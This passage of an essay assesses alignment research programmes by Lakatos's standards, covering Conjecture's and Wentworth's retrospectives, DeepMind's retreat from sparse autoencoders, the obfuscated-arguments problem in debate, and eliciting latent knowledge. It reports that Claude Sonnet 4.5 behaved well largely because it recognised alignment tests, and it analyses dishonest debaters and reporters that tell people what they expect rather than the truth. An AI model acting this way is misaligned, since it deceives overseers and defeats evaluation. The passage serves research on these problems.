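Conjecture reviewed its own projects in turn. Its interpretability team had proposed that geometric regions called polytopes, rather than single neurons, might be the basic units of a neural network. Conjecture now rated the practical use of this idea as negligible, because it didn't let anyone do anything new. A long essay on how to think about models like GPT had taken months and was popular, but experienced researchers had not found it helpful. The company's work on the philosophy of alignment research had described the difficulty without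 reducing it. An incubator called Refine was meant to produce radically different research agendas from its five participants, but it did not, and Conjecture decided not to run it again.

The retrospective compares only one of these projects, Refine, with a definite earlier goal. Conjecture says the essay on models made "much slower progress than expected", but doesn't mention what it had expected or when. It judged the rest only by whether the work had lowered the probability that AI ends in disaster. Few eight-month-old organisations could meet that standard, and a test that hardly anyone can pass does little to separate good projects from bad ones. Lakatos quoted Meehl's similar complaint about tests that a theory can hardly fail.

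Conjecture blamed its working methods, saying it had polished papers for too long and waited too long for evidence. It planned short research cycles, quicker publication and one agenda in place of several. It reported that its interpretability team had learned more in the previous two months than in the first six. The company's overall aims had not changed. By mid-2023, though, it had moved to a new agenda called cognitive emulation, which aims to build AI that reasons in ways people can follow.

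One of the company's complaints was that it had spent a few months "over-optimizing" its research to make it legible to funders, which slowed the research down. Any funder who asks for better records should take that seriously. But the company seems to have spent that time making results look finished. A dated list of what a team expects to find takes an afternoon to write and doesn't need to impress anyone.

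Conjecture also kept some of its work private, under a policy on information that might be dangerous to spread. It published the policy so that outsiders could hold Conjecture to it, and hoped other organisations would adopt similar policies. By November, as far as it knew, none had publicly committed to doing so.

### Wentworth's yearly updates

John Wentworth published an account of his research agenda near the end of every year from 2021 to 2025. In the first, *The Plan* (2021), he proposed to clear up the basic confusions about what agents and their goals are, and then to build an AI that learns human values and acts on them.

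His work depends on the idea of natural abstraction, that the world favours certain ways of summarising it, so very different minds will arrive at the same concepts. He often uses a gas in a box as an example. The molecules collide so chaotically that any small uncertainty about them grows quickly. Soon no person, alien or superintelligence can predict anything about the gas beyond what follows from its energy, its volume and the number of molecules. If concepts like "human" or "tree" are natural in the same sense, researchers might be able to find them inside an AI and use them to tell it what to aim for.

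In *The Plan – 2022 Update* (2022), Wentworth quoted several of his falsifiable forecasts and checked them. The table lists four of his forecasts and how each turned out.

| Forecast | Made | What Wentworth reported later |
|---|---|---|
| Better than a 50% chance that the plan works before very capable AI arrives | 2021 | Slightly more optimistic in 2022; below 50% for a good outcome by the end of 2024 |
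| Efficient algorithms for finding abstractions, ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022 | 2021 | "Basically didn't happen" (2022) |
| Alignment acquires a shared roadmap and set of tools within about five years | 2021 | Somewhat ahead of schedule in 2022; hope largely given up by the end of 2024 |
| 40% chance that within one to two years the field works mainly on decoding the internal language of neural networks | 2022 | Not scored in the 2025 update |

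The 2022 update also shows why it matters when a forecast is published. Wentworth wrote that his progress was in line with an eight-year estimate, three years for the theory and five for putting it into practice. He had made this estimate privately the year before and first revealed it in the update. He had no reason to mislead anyone, but readers could not check the estimate against anything he had published when he made it.

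Theory had progressed faster than he expected and practice more slowly. He called that combination a potential red flag, because it can mean that a theory is losing touch with reality, but he wasn't worried yet because the differences were small. An attempt to find natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, had basically failed. Another attempt, in a network that generates images, had worked "quite well".

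Two years later, the theory was still hard to put into practice. Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell had spent three to four months on an image editor based on it. The editor worked badly, and they learned so little from it that they called the project a major mistake. When a reader reminded him of the red flag, Wentworth answered that putting the theory into practice had been about as hard as he expected. He added that the image experiment he had praised in 2022 had succeeded to about the same degree as this one. He had set a higher bar the second time. Someone comparing only the verdicts, "quite well" and then a mistake, would have thought the results had got worse.

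In *The Plan – 2025 Update*, Wentworth (2025) reported that his plan had hardly changed in two years. He regarded natural latents as a major foothold, and arguably the only rigorous one so far. A natural latent is, roughly, information that many parts of a system each carry and that accounts for how those parts are related, as the temperature does in a gas. He described the search for the next foothold as "wide open". He listed unsolved problems in some detail, but did not score any of his earlier forecasts. One reader, judging by Wentworth's own account of how close he was, doubted that he was making much progress and suspected that he had built a general theory from too few examples. Another asked what had happened to his estimate of when very capable AI would arrive. His five-year forecast from 2021 falls due in December 2026.

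Wentworth has changed some of his views, but in every update he has kept the claim that abstraction is the main bottleneck. In 2022 he stopped treating human values as the only worthwhile target and began to take corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it, seriously. This didn't change his daily work, because he thinks nearly every approach to alignment requires an understanding of abstraction. That is a good reason to work on the problem, but it also makes the agenda hard to test, since he can change his mind about the goal without changing the research.

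### Checking, blaming and carrying on

Wentworth's 2022 update checks predictions better than the other accounts do, and he seems to have done less of this since. MIRI used numbers to check its forecasts for published research, but judged its undisclosed research only against general aims. Redwood had one clear goal and admitted missing it. In all four cases the researchers assessed their own work, which makes outside readers valuable. A reader questioned Redwood's result in the comments before Redwood withdrew its optimistic tone, which he could do because the report gave the figures of 13 and 26 minutes.

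None of these researchers gave up their agenda's central claims, which Lakatos called its "hard core". Soares came closest when he listed a flawed theory among three possible causes of failure, while Redwood and Conjecture mostly blamed how they had carried out the work. Lakatos expected scientists to protect their central claims, so he would not have objected. A funder therefore can't treat an admission of failure as a sign that a programme is degenerating, or a confident update as a sign that it is progressing. Redwood's team was probably in a better position after its second account than after its first, because by then it knew why the classifier had failed and had a better task to propose.

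The accounts differ most in what the researchers did next. MIRI gave up its 2017 directions as its main work but kept supporting them on a smaller scale for at least two more years. Conjecture replaced most of its projects within about a year. Redwood kept its method and changed the task, and Wentworth is still working on abstraction. None of the four stopped because a rival had done better on the same problem, which is how Lakatos thought research programmes usually lost. Only Wentworth compared his approach with a rival's in any detail, explaining why he expected to make faster progress than MIRI.

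Donors also waited very different lengths of time for bad news. Redwood corrected its report within about four months. Three years after starting work on its new research directions, MIRI said they had largely failed. A year earlier, in December 2019, while trying to raise $1 million from donors, it had reported "steady progress" on them, though it added that the concrete results so far were disappointing. By the time of the later report, MIRI had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy that year, expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million over the year, and was not holding a fundraiser.

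## What do published negative results in alignment contain?

In 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team cut back its main line of research, sparse autoencoders (SAEs), partly because a much simpler method had beaten them at a task the team had chosen itself. Lakatos expected this kind of defeat. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a model does by examining its internals. SAEs, on which the team had spent much of 2024, break a model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once. The team's posts cover its early hopes, the failed test and the change of strategy.

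Some negative results come from finding a flaw in a method's reasoning rather than from a failed experiment. In 2020, two researchers working on AI debate reported such a flaw in their own method, and nobody published a good answer for more than four years.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

As a language model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. Most of these numbers respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept a direction, which is a particular pattern across the whole list. The patterns overlap, but they seldom interfere badly with each other because any one sentence involves only a few concepts.

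An SAE is a small separate network that tries to recover those patterns. Its encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activations as a sum:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

Each d is a direction, each z is the strength of that feature in the text, and b is a fixed offset. Training adjusts the network to make the following quantity small:

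‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second, weighted by λ, is a penalty for using features. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of z. The list z can be very long. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features on a model that has 2,304 activations at each layer.

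Researchers don't specify which concepts an SAE should learn. They work out afterwards what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, or by asking another model to do so. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) lists features that other researchers had labelled "Byzantine Empire", "Meningitis symptoms" and "Everything's bigger in Texas". Researchers can also increase a feature's activation by hand. When Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the chatbot mentioned the bridge in all its answers.

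Nobody has a list of the concepts a model really uses, so nobody can check whether an SAE has found them. For the first couple of years, researchers mostly measured how accurately an SAE rebuilt the model's activations for a given number of active features.

### What DeepMind hoped for

*Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, published in April 2024, is a set of short pieces that the Google DeepMind team thought fell below the standard of a paper. The team's two main stated goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. The update includes negative results, and the team warns readers to expect some of its claims to be wrong.

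One of the more encouraging results concerned steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change what it writes. Earlier researchers had made GPT-2 XL write angrily by taking its activations for "Anger", subtracting those for "Calm", and adding the difference while it completed the sentence "I think you're". The DeepMind researchers found one SAE feature for anger and added only that, which produced more angry text than the earlier method for the same loss of general performance. But when they tried to make the model talk about weddings, keeping only the features they could interpret worked much worse than using the original vector.

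The researchers called this one of the first cases of SAEs helping anyone to control a language model, but said in the same piece that they were unsure how useful SAE research would be for safety. That was a fair description of mixed evidence. But the two goals they listed were tasks, and they could have completed both without learning whether SAEs were useful. The larger hopes appeared in print later, in 2025, when a member of the team wrote that people had wanted SAEs to find unknown concepts, represent them crisply and, ideally, break a model's activity down completely.

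### Looking for harmful intent

By early 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted a test that SAEs could fail, and they published one that March. They reasoned that SAEs should already make something new possible if they were ever going to help with ambitious tasks. They looked for a task that other people cared about, that had a measurable outcome, and where SAEs might have an advantage.

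The team chose to detect harmful intent in chatbot prompts. The standard tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. It gives each activation a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The team also built probes that used between one and 50 SAE features instead of raw activations. It expected ordinary probes to do better on familiar kinds of prompt. It expected SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar ones, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts seemed less likely to rely on quirks of the training data.

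The training set had 4,046 prompts. Some were harmful requests, a number of them wrapped in jailbreaks, text meant to trick a model into complying. Others only looked harmful, such as an instruction to count the words in the harmful request that followed. The 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from different collections of requests and used different jailbreaks and harmless instructions, such as asking the model to repeat the text in capitals.

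The team scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts, 1.0 on fresh prompts of the same kind and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature separated even the training prompts properly. Probes with about 20 features did, and they also did well on fresh prompts of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had expected the reverse. Training the SAEs further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

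A second measurement suggests one reason. The team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructed activations to see how much relevant information the SAE loses. The score fell by 0.0018 on new prompts of the familiar kind and by 0.048, more than 25 times as much, on unfamiliar prompts. So the SAEs were discarding information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts. The researchers could not tell whether this was because "harmful intent" isn't a simple combination of concepts inside the model, or because it is and their SAEs had failed to learn those concepts.

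SAEs did help the researchers find flaws in their data. While examining the most useful features, they noticed one for question marks and realised that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and similar clues before the final comparison. The linear probe also benefited from this cleaning, so the scores slightly understate what SAEs contributed.

The team announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment" and speculated that the field had somewhat over-invested in SAEs. It called the one experiment disheartening but not enough to justify the change. It also considered other groups' reported failures at removing dangerous knowledge from models and at steering them, and the fact that the few clear successes came from rather contrived settings. The team said it might return to this research if it found an especially promising direction or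 somebody made significant progress on the main faults of SAEs.

The group published all this as an informal post because it "didn't consider [it] a good fit for turning into a paper". A funder who read only journals and conference proceedings would have missed one of the field's biggest groups explaining why it was moving its staff to other work.

### 113 datasets

A result from one task is weak evidence, since SAEs might just be bad at detecting harmful intent. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE probes on 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page, whether a named athlete played basketball or whether one sentence followed logically from another.

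They did not expect SAEs to help when clean data was plentiful, so they made conditions harder in four ways. They cut the number of training examples to as few as two, made one answer far more common than the other, and mislabeled up to half of the training examples. On eight datasets, they also changed the test prompts, for example by translating them into another language.

The choice of baselines was just as careful. The team had five standard methods, among them logistic regression (the usual way to train a linear probe), nearest neighbours and a small neural network. It would have been easy to train many SAE probes, pick whichever did best on the test data and announce a win. Instead the researchers imitated someone who has to choose a method before seeing the test. They picked the best of the five on separate validation data and recorded its test score, then repeated the procedure with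 SAE probes among the options. The difference between the two scores is what SAEs add to a practitioner's toolkit. (With wrong labels or changed prompts the validation data would mislead, so there they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression.)

SAE probes added nothing on average in any condition. With plentiful, balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the overall score went down slightly. In one failure on changed prompts, a single feature detected almost perfectly whether an English sentence contained the phrase "living room", with a score of 0.99. The score dropped to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French, because the feature had responded to the English words and not to the idea of a living room.

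The researchers also nearly reported a success. SAE probes that read only the last word of a prompt beat the baseline on 2.2% of datasets, and SAE probes that used the whole prompt beat it on 19.6%. But the baseline was still reading only the last word. When the researchers let the baseline use the whole prompt too, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that a weak baseline may explain it, but they could not get the dataset to check.

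In their introduction, they write that there were "surprisingly few negative results" on whether SAEs help with practical tasks, and they knew of two. There were also few convincing positive results, so the literature at the start of 2025 contained many papers on improving SAEs and very little on whether anyone should use them. The papers don't show how many groups had tried SAEs, failed and published nothing.

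Negative results can be published: Kantamneni and colleagues' result appeared in the proceedings of a leading machine learning conference in 2025. It should not count as a fully independent confirmation of DeepMind's result, however, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-authored both write-ups.

### The defence

In the comments on DeepMind's post, Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment did not test what people had claimed for SAEs. Even if an SAE captured every concept in the model and lost nothing, he would not expect a probe built on a few of its features to handle unfamiliar prompts much better than an ordinary linear probe. He thought the team had tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts, which is an interesting hypothesis but not one about SAEs.

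This is a good objection, and both teams had partly anticipated it. Kantamneni and colleagues list as a limitation that even a model's true concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage. DeepMind's researchers wrote that they had become much less sure that an ideal SAE should win. A member of the DeepMind team replied to Marks that slightly worse results would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. He also repeated that the decision rested on several failures together, and said that good uses should not be so hard to find if SAEs were as good as people had hoped.

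Peng and colleagues offered a more general defence in a 2026 conference position paper, *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They argued that the published results showed SAEs doing badly at acting on known concepts, where a researcher already knows what to detect or steer towards. SAEs had done well at discovering unknown concepts, such as what it is about a headline that makes people click on it. A linear probe cannot do that, because it needs examples already labelled with the concept.

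Peng and colleagues drew this line after the results were in, so by Lakatos's standard its neat fit with those results doesn't count in its favor. It does imply a prediction that could turn out to be false, which is that SAEs will keep beating other methods at discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues had already found one discouraging case. An SAE feature led them to suspect that a well-known grammar dataset contained many wrong labels. This seemed to be a real discovery until they found that logistic regression picked out the same kind of mistakes, though they still thought SAEs made such things quicker to notice. Peng and colleagues' claim needs to be tested as the claim about probing was, on a range of discovery tasks that someone also tries hard to do without an SAE.

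This claim is also narrower than the original. Of the three things people hoped for in 2024, it includes discovering unknown concepts but not crisp representation or complete decomposition.

### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had given up trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. The team would instead work on whatever problems seemed most useful for making advanced AI safe, using the simplest method that worked. Under the heading "Aren't You Just Giving Up?", the team answered that strictly speaking it was, at least on complete reverse-engineering. The retrospectives from MIRI, Redwood, Conjecture and Wentworth contain no statement as direct about giving up a central aim.

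The team thought it had made "significant tactical errors" with SAEs. It had judged progress by how well they reconstructed activations, but nobody knew how to translate better reconstruction into anything SAEs could do. The team felt it had learned little about the main question in the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper set off excitement about SAEs. It planned to use proxy tasks from then on, meaning measurable problems on today's models that stand in for a real goal, and it proposed checking after about two weeks whether an exploratory project was making progress.

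The DeepMind team gave a recent example from Anthropic, which had found that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved perfectly in alignment tests, largely because it could tell that they were tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations associated with noticing a test, subtracted it, and saw misaligned behaviour in about 8% of cases. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. In a footnote, the DeepMind team says that a year earlier it "would certainly have predicted" that SAEs would make this easier. The admission is honest, but nobody had written the prediction down in 2024, so readers could not hold the team to it.

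In an approving comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader wrote that "most people pivot quietly." Another worried that the post's way of choosing projects would steer researchers away from real discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance how their theories would be useful. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability work now has to compete with methods that ignore a model's insides and have none of its overhead, so the work that survives this competition may not be the work that produces understanding. The DeepMind team accepts that some of the field should continue curiosity-driven research but thinks too much of it does.

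### Sparse autoencoders in 2026

Later results were also negative, and some concerned the measurements themselves. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they set an important part to random values and kept it at or close to those values throughout training. If the usual measures reflect real learning, the restricted versions should do far worse. They scored 0.87 against the ordinary SAEs' 0.90 on how well people or models can interpret the features, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing a model's answers. The team also tested SAEs on artificial data in which it knew all the true features. In the more realistic of two set-ups, three of four popular SAE designs accounted for 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features, while the fourth recovered 43%.

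Those results weaken the case for SAEs, but also, a little, the case against them, because a measure that misses good SAEs can't reliably identify bad ones either. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six common measures and advised researchers to stop using two of them. At some settings, both scored an SAE lower the longer it trained. The most reliable measure was the one built from Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. DeepMind's researchers had argued in 2025 that a task SAEs fail at is still useful because it can measure later progress, and the 113 datasets have since served that purpose.

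Some researchers are trying to repair SAEs. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues for keeping the idea of sparse features but changing how researchers find them. In a small artificial example, an SAE fails on combinations of concepts absent from its training data, while a slower procedure that computes the features separately for each input succeeds. However, the paper traces the main problem to the directions an SAE learns, so computing each feature's strength more accurately would not be enough by itself. Linear probes can also fail on new combinations when there are more concepts than activations. In 2024, DeepMind tried a similar replacement for the encoder and found that it reconstructed activations more accurately. In November 2026, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared standard SAEs with a modified design.

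People also still use SAEs. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, offers a newer set that DeepMind built for its Gemma 3 models. The company Goodfire retired its public SAE demonstration in February 2026, though its notice gives no reason. Anthropic has since developed a way to translate a model's activations directly into text, and Subhash Kantamneni is among the researchers who worked on it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that SAEs taught the company a great deal but that their output is still hard to read. SAEs now seem to be one tool among several, roughly as DeepMind predicted.

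### An argument nobody can fault

In debate, two AI systems argue over a question in front of a human judge who could not answer it alone. A debater supports its answer by splitting it into smaller claims. The opponent picks the claim it thinks is wrong, the first debater splits that claim, and they repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check. The judge follows only one path through an argument that may be enormous. A false conclusion must rest on at least one false step, and an honest opponent can lead the judge to that step.

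That last sentence assumes the honest opponent knows where the false step is. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who had been running practice debates between people on physics questions, reported in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020) that a dishonest debater can build an argument so large that the opponent is sure it contains a mistake but cannot find it.

An invented example shows how. A 600-digit number is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but we assume the judge can't follow the test, and no publicly known method will find the factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater says the number is prime, divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into a million ranges, and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these million claims is false. The honest opponent knows this from the quick test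 but can't tell which claim it is, so it has to pick a range blindly and will almost certainly pick one without a factor. Cross-examining the dishonest debater doesn't help, because it doesn't know where the factor is either.

The judge cannot reject every argument of this sort, because a debate about a number that really is prime could look the same. An honest debater could make the same million claims, all of them true, and a dishonest opponent could say there was a mistake that it couldn't find.

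Barnes and Christiano needed no statistics or baseline for this negative result, because the case for debate was a general claim about what honest debaters can do, and they found a kind of argument for which that claim fails. They also published the result in enough detail for people elsewhere to work on it, which MIRI did not do when its undisclosed research failed in the same month.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras gave an answer in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Irving was the lead author of the 2018 paper that proposed debate. In the new version, one system, the prover, still splits its answer into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true and no longer has to point to a false one. The prover then chooses a claim and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues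 from there.

In the example, an honest estimator can give each of the million ranges a 999,999 in 1,000,000 chance of containing no factor. The dishonest prover has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong, which it cannot do without knowing where the factor is. The remaining one-in-a-million chances add up to one expected factor, which is enough to defeat the claim that the number is prime.

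The three researchers proved that, under their assumptions, an honest system can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. The most important assumption here is stability, which means that an honest prover must be able to find an argument whose conclusion doesn't change if the probabilities of the individual steps shift slightly. The argument from the million ranges fails this test, because moving each range from certainty to 999,999 in 1,000,000 reverses the conclusion. A prover with a real prime would therefore need another argument. Short proofs exist for primes, but for many of the questions people would like to ask an advanced AI, nobody knows whether a stable argument exists.

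### Patch or progress?

The researchers changed only the rules of debate and kept its central claim, that truth is easier to defend than falsehood. Lakatos would have asked whether the new rules do anything more than avoid the counterexample.

Brown-Cohen and his colleagues addressed the problem of obfuscated arguments by finding the hidden assumption in the old reasoning and replacing it with one they could state exactly. Their dishonest prover can obfuscate freely, and under the theorem's assumptions it still loses. The new condition instead limits which true answers an honest prover can establish. This is better than declaring that debate works so long as nobody uses an obfuscated argument, which would be monster-barring, like saying that a hollow cube is not really a polyhedron.

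The condition also has testable consequences. If models were trained to debate under the new rules on two sets of about equally hard questions, one with stable arguments available and one without, honest provers should win on the first set and struggle on the second. The old version of debate gives no reason to expect that difference, so the change looks theoretically progressive in Lakatos's sense. It doesn't establish empirical progress, because a theorem about ideal debaters is not evidence that trained models will behave like them.

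If a debate experiment fails, researchers can always say afterwards that the questions must have lacked stable arguments. If they do that every time, no experiment can count as evidence against debate. They can avoid this by sorting the questions by whether they have stable arguments before they train anything. A funder could reasonably require this as a condition of the grant.

This answer came four and a half years after the report of the problem. A funder reviewing debate in 2023 would have seen a serious published objection with no full solution, and might have concluded that the agenda was stuck.

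### From a failed test to a failing agenda

None of these results shows that mechanistic interpretability or debate is failing, and most of their authors were careful not to claim that. To judge SAEs in general from the finding that SAE probes underperformed at detecting harmful intent, a funder has to believe at least three more things: that the SAEs tested were good ones, that SAEs ought to succeed at this task, and that no modest fix is likely to change the outcome.

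DeepMind's researchers did fairly well on the first, since they retrained their SAEs in several ways before giving up. Marks attacked them on the second. They had a partial answer, because they had picked the task themselves, believing it suited SAEs, which makes it much harder to call unfair. But they first published that belief together with the result, so outsiders have only the team's word for what it expected. A paragraph in the 2024 update naming the task and the expected winner would have settled that with very little effort.

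Kantamneni and colleagues have the best evidence on the third. They tested eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, most of them promoted as rebuilding activations better or more efficiently. The newer designs were slightly better for probing, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. This is the kind of series that Lakatos wanted to judge. For more than a year, researchers improved SAEs by the field's own measure without clearly making them better for this task. As a sign of degeneration, that would worry me more than any single failure.

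Even so, the result counts against one version of the SAE agenda, the hope for a complete and crisp account of everything a model represents. It is little evidence against using SAEs to discover things nobody thought to look for, and even less against interpretability as a whole, because the linear probe that outperformed SAEs at DeepMind also works on a model's internal activity. Marks, however, doesn't count a probe as interpretability when people use it only to classify prompts, and he thinks researchers should lower their opinion of the whole field a little each time such a simple method wins. Funders will meet the same disagreement over failed methods for eliciting latent knowledge.

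Funders benefit most when a team states what it will do about a bad result. DeepMind's team did this. It moved people off SAE research, kept using SAEs for tasks where they had proved useful, and described in rather general terms what might lead it to resume that research. Kantamneni and colleagues called their study a single data point and left the decision to others, which was reasonable because they were evaluating a method, not running an agenda. Neither team had announced before its experiment what score would lead it to change course. If it had, a funder could have checked the decision against that threshold instead of relying on the team's own account of its disappointment.

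## What has been reported about eliciting latent knowledge since 2021?

Paul Christiano, one of the two researchers who reported the flaw in debate, came to think that a harder problem would remain even if debate worked perfectly. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to get a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) recommended their work in *ARC's first technical report* (2021) as the clearest guide to its plans. ARC lists only five full-time researchers, including Christiano, but since 2021 it has published forecasts, run a prize contest and reported two large changes of approach. A former employee has also published a detailed critique.

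### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and his co-authors explain the problem with a story about a diamond in a vault. An AI runs the vault's defences, which are too complicated for the owner to operate. One part, the predictor, takes the latest camera footage and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Another part searches for a series of actions whose predicted footage people like.

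The owner can't follow the actions but can watch the predicted video, and a plan looks good if the diamond is still on its pedestal at the end. But a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, produces the same video. To predict that video correctly, the predictor's calculations must include information about the trick. This information is its latent knowledge. If the owner could get an honest answer about whether the diamond was still there, nobody would need to understand how the trick worked.

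The obvious method is to give the predictor a second output, the reporter, and train it to answer questions. People label simple cases where they are sure what happened and hope the reporter will keep answering correctly in cases they can't judge.

At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in this training. A direct translator puts the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Nothing in the simple cases fools people, so both reporters give the same answers and training doesn't clearly favour the honest one. If people make even a few mistakes in their labels, training favours the human simulator, because the simulator copies those mistakes. The reporters disagree only when the AI finds a trick that people can't see, which is when the owner needs the truth.

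The researchers limited the problem to plain questions about the physical world to which the model clearly has the answer. An argument about what "knowing" means would not count against a proposal. The limit doesn't exclude any of the cases that defeated their own proposals, so it isn't the monster-barring that Lakatos criticized.

### Builder and breaker

ARC tested ideas for training a reporter in a two-role game played on paper. The builder proposes a training method. The breaker describes a situation in which the method would produce a bad reporter, and must explain how the predictor works there and why the bad reporter would do as well in training as the good one. The builder can argue that the situation is impossible, but needs a new method if that argument fails.

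The situation the breaker proposes only has to be possible. Christiano and colleagues chose this strict rule because they feared that a method could work on models about as capable as people and then fail soon afterwards, with little warning. They also expected to learn faster, because they could check many ideas on paper in the time one experiment would take.

In one round, the builder suggests having a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool other people who are watching. The operator then labels the video correctly even when the observers are wrong. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of any of them, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates this observer answers incorrectly and is penalized, while the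 direct translator answers correctly.

The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more careful observer, one who checks for all one hundred weaknesses. It therefore catches number 9 and every other trick a human operator could invent, and it does as well in training as the direct translator. When the AI later uses a fact about transistors that no human knows, the reporter reports that the diamond is safe. The builder had assumed that tricks invented by people would expose every bad reporter.

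The table gives four of the other proposals that the researchers considered.

| Builder's proposal | Why it might favour the direct translator | Breaker's counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI assistants to teach people more before they label the cases | People would recognise tricks that they now miss | Training a predictor may be a cheaper way to gain knowledge than anything like human science, so the predictor stays ahead |
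| Penalise complicated reporters | The translator only has to locate each human concept, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | With a big enough predictor, translating could be more complicated than imitating a person |
| Penalise reporters that use late stages of the predictor's calculation | The predictor works out that a theft has happened before it works out the final footage | The predictor may be able to tell what a person will believe before it can tell what is true |
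| Penalise reporters whose answers in different cases don't fit together | An honest reporter is consistent without any extra effort | A bad reporter could learn to tell consistent stories |

A cautious thief makes the counterexample about timing easier to see. The thief rigs the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can infer that people will believe the diamond is safe, though it hasn't yet computed whether the thief will take it. A reporter that answers as early as possible will say the diamond is safe.

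This is good work if judged, as in *Proofs and Refutations*, by how researchers respond to counterexamples. The proposal about the human operator failed because people can't think of every trick, and the next proposal tried to fix that. But every proposal met a counterexample, and the same team came up with both the proposals and the counterexamples. The researchers were frank about how strong the counterexamples were, calling their case against consistency checks "very far from watertight" and leaving open whether a clever set of training cases could make penalties on computing time work.

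### The first forecasts

In the 2021 report, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at about 50%. He gave a 25% chance of progress within a year major enough to qualitatively change ARC's picture of the problem. His co-authors held different views, but together they were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem was hard.

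These forecasts are difficult to grade. The 50% forecast is about whether a solution exists, so only a solution or a convincing argument that there can't be one would settle it. The 25% forecast had a deadline, but nobody wrote down what would count as major progress. ARC's approach changed a great deal during 2022, but the forecast doesn't help readers tell whether ARC had learned something or run out of ideas.

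The researchers concentrated on finding how a model's concepts correspond to human ones, which they called ontology identification. They were unsure whether this made up 50% or 5% of the problem's remaining difficulty.

### A prize for new ideas

In early 2022, ARC invited the public to propose training strategies for eliciting latent knowledge. In *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), it offered $5,000 for a strategy that survived all the counterexamples already published, and $50,000 for one that ARC hadn't considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. ARC listed nine features of a difficult case, including a predictor far larger than any human model of the world and tampering that no later action could reveal. Contestants had to handle all nine together or argue that some of them were impossible.

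ARC first judged the 30 proposals submitted before 14 January and awarded $70,000 to eight people, including Jacob Hilton, who is now ARC's vice-president of research. According to ARC's summary of the contest, it received 197 proposals in total and awarded $274,000. Nobody won $50,000, and the awards consisted of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each.

ARC's *ELK prize results* (2022) presents strategies from the contest and counterexamples to them. Some contestants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. A direct translator should do well under these tests because it reads that internal state, whereas a human simulator seems to need only the video.

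The counterexample is a human simulator that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness. If the video leaves a person unsure whether a box behind the pedestal is full or empty, the simulator uses the internal state to pick which of the two to report. Its answers are then hard to predict and sensitive to the internal state, but a person could have guessed any of them from the video.

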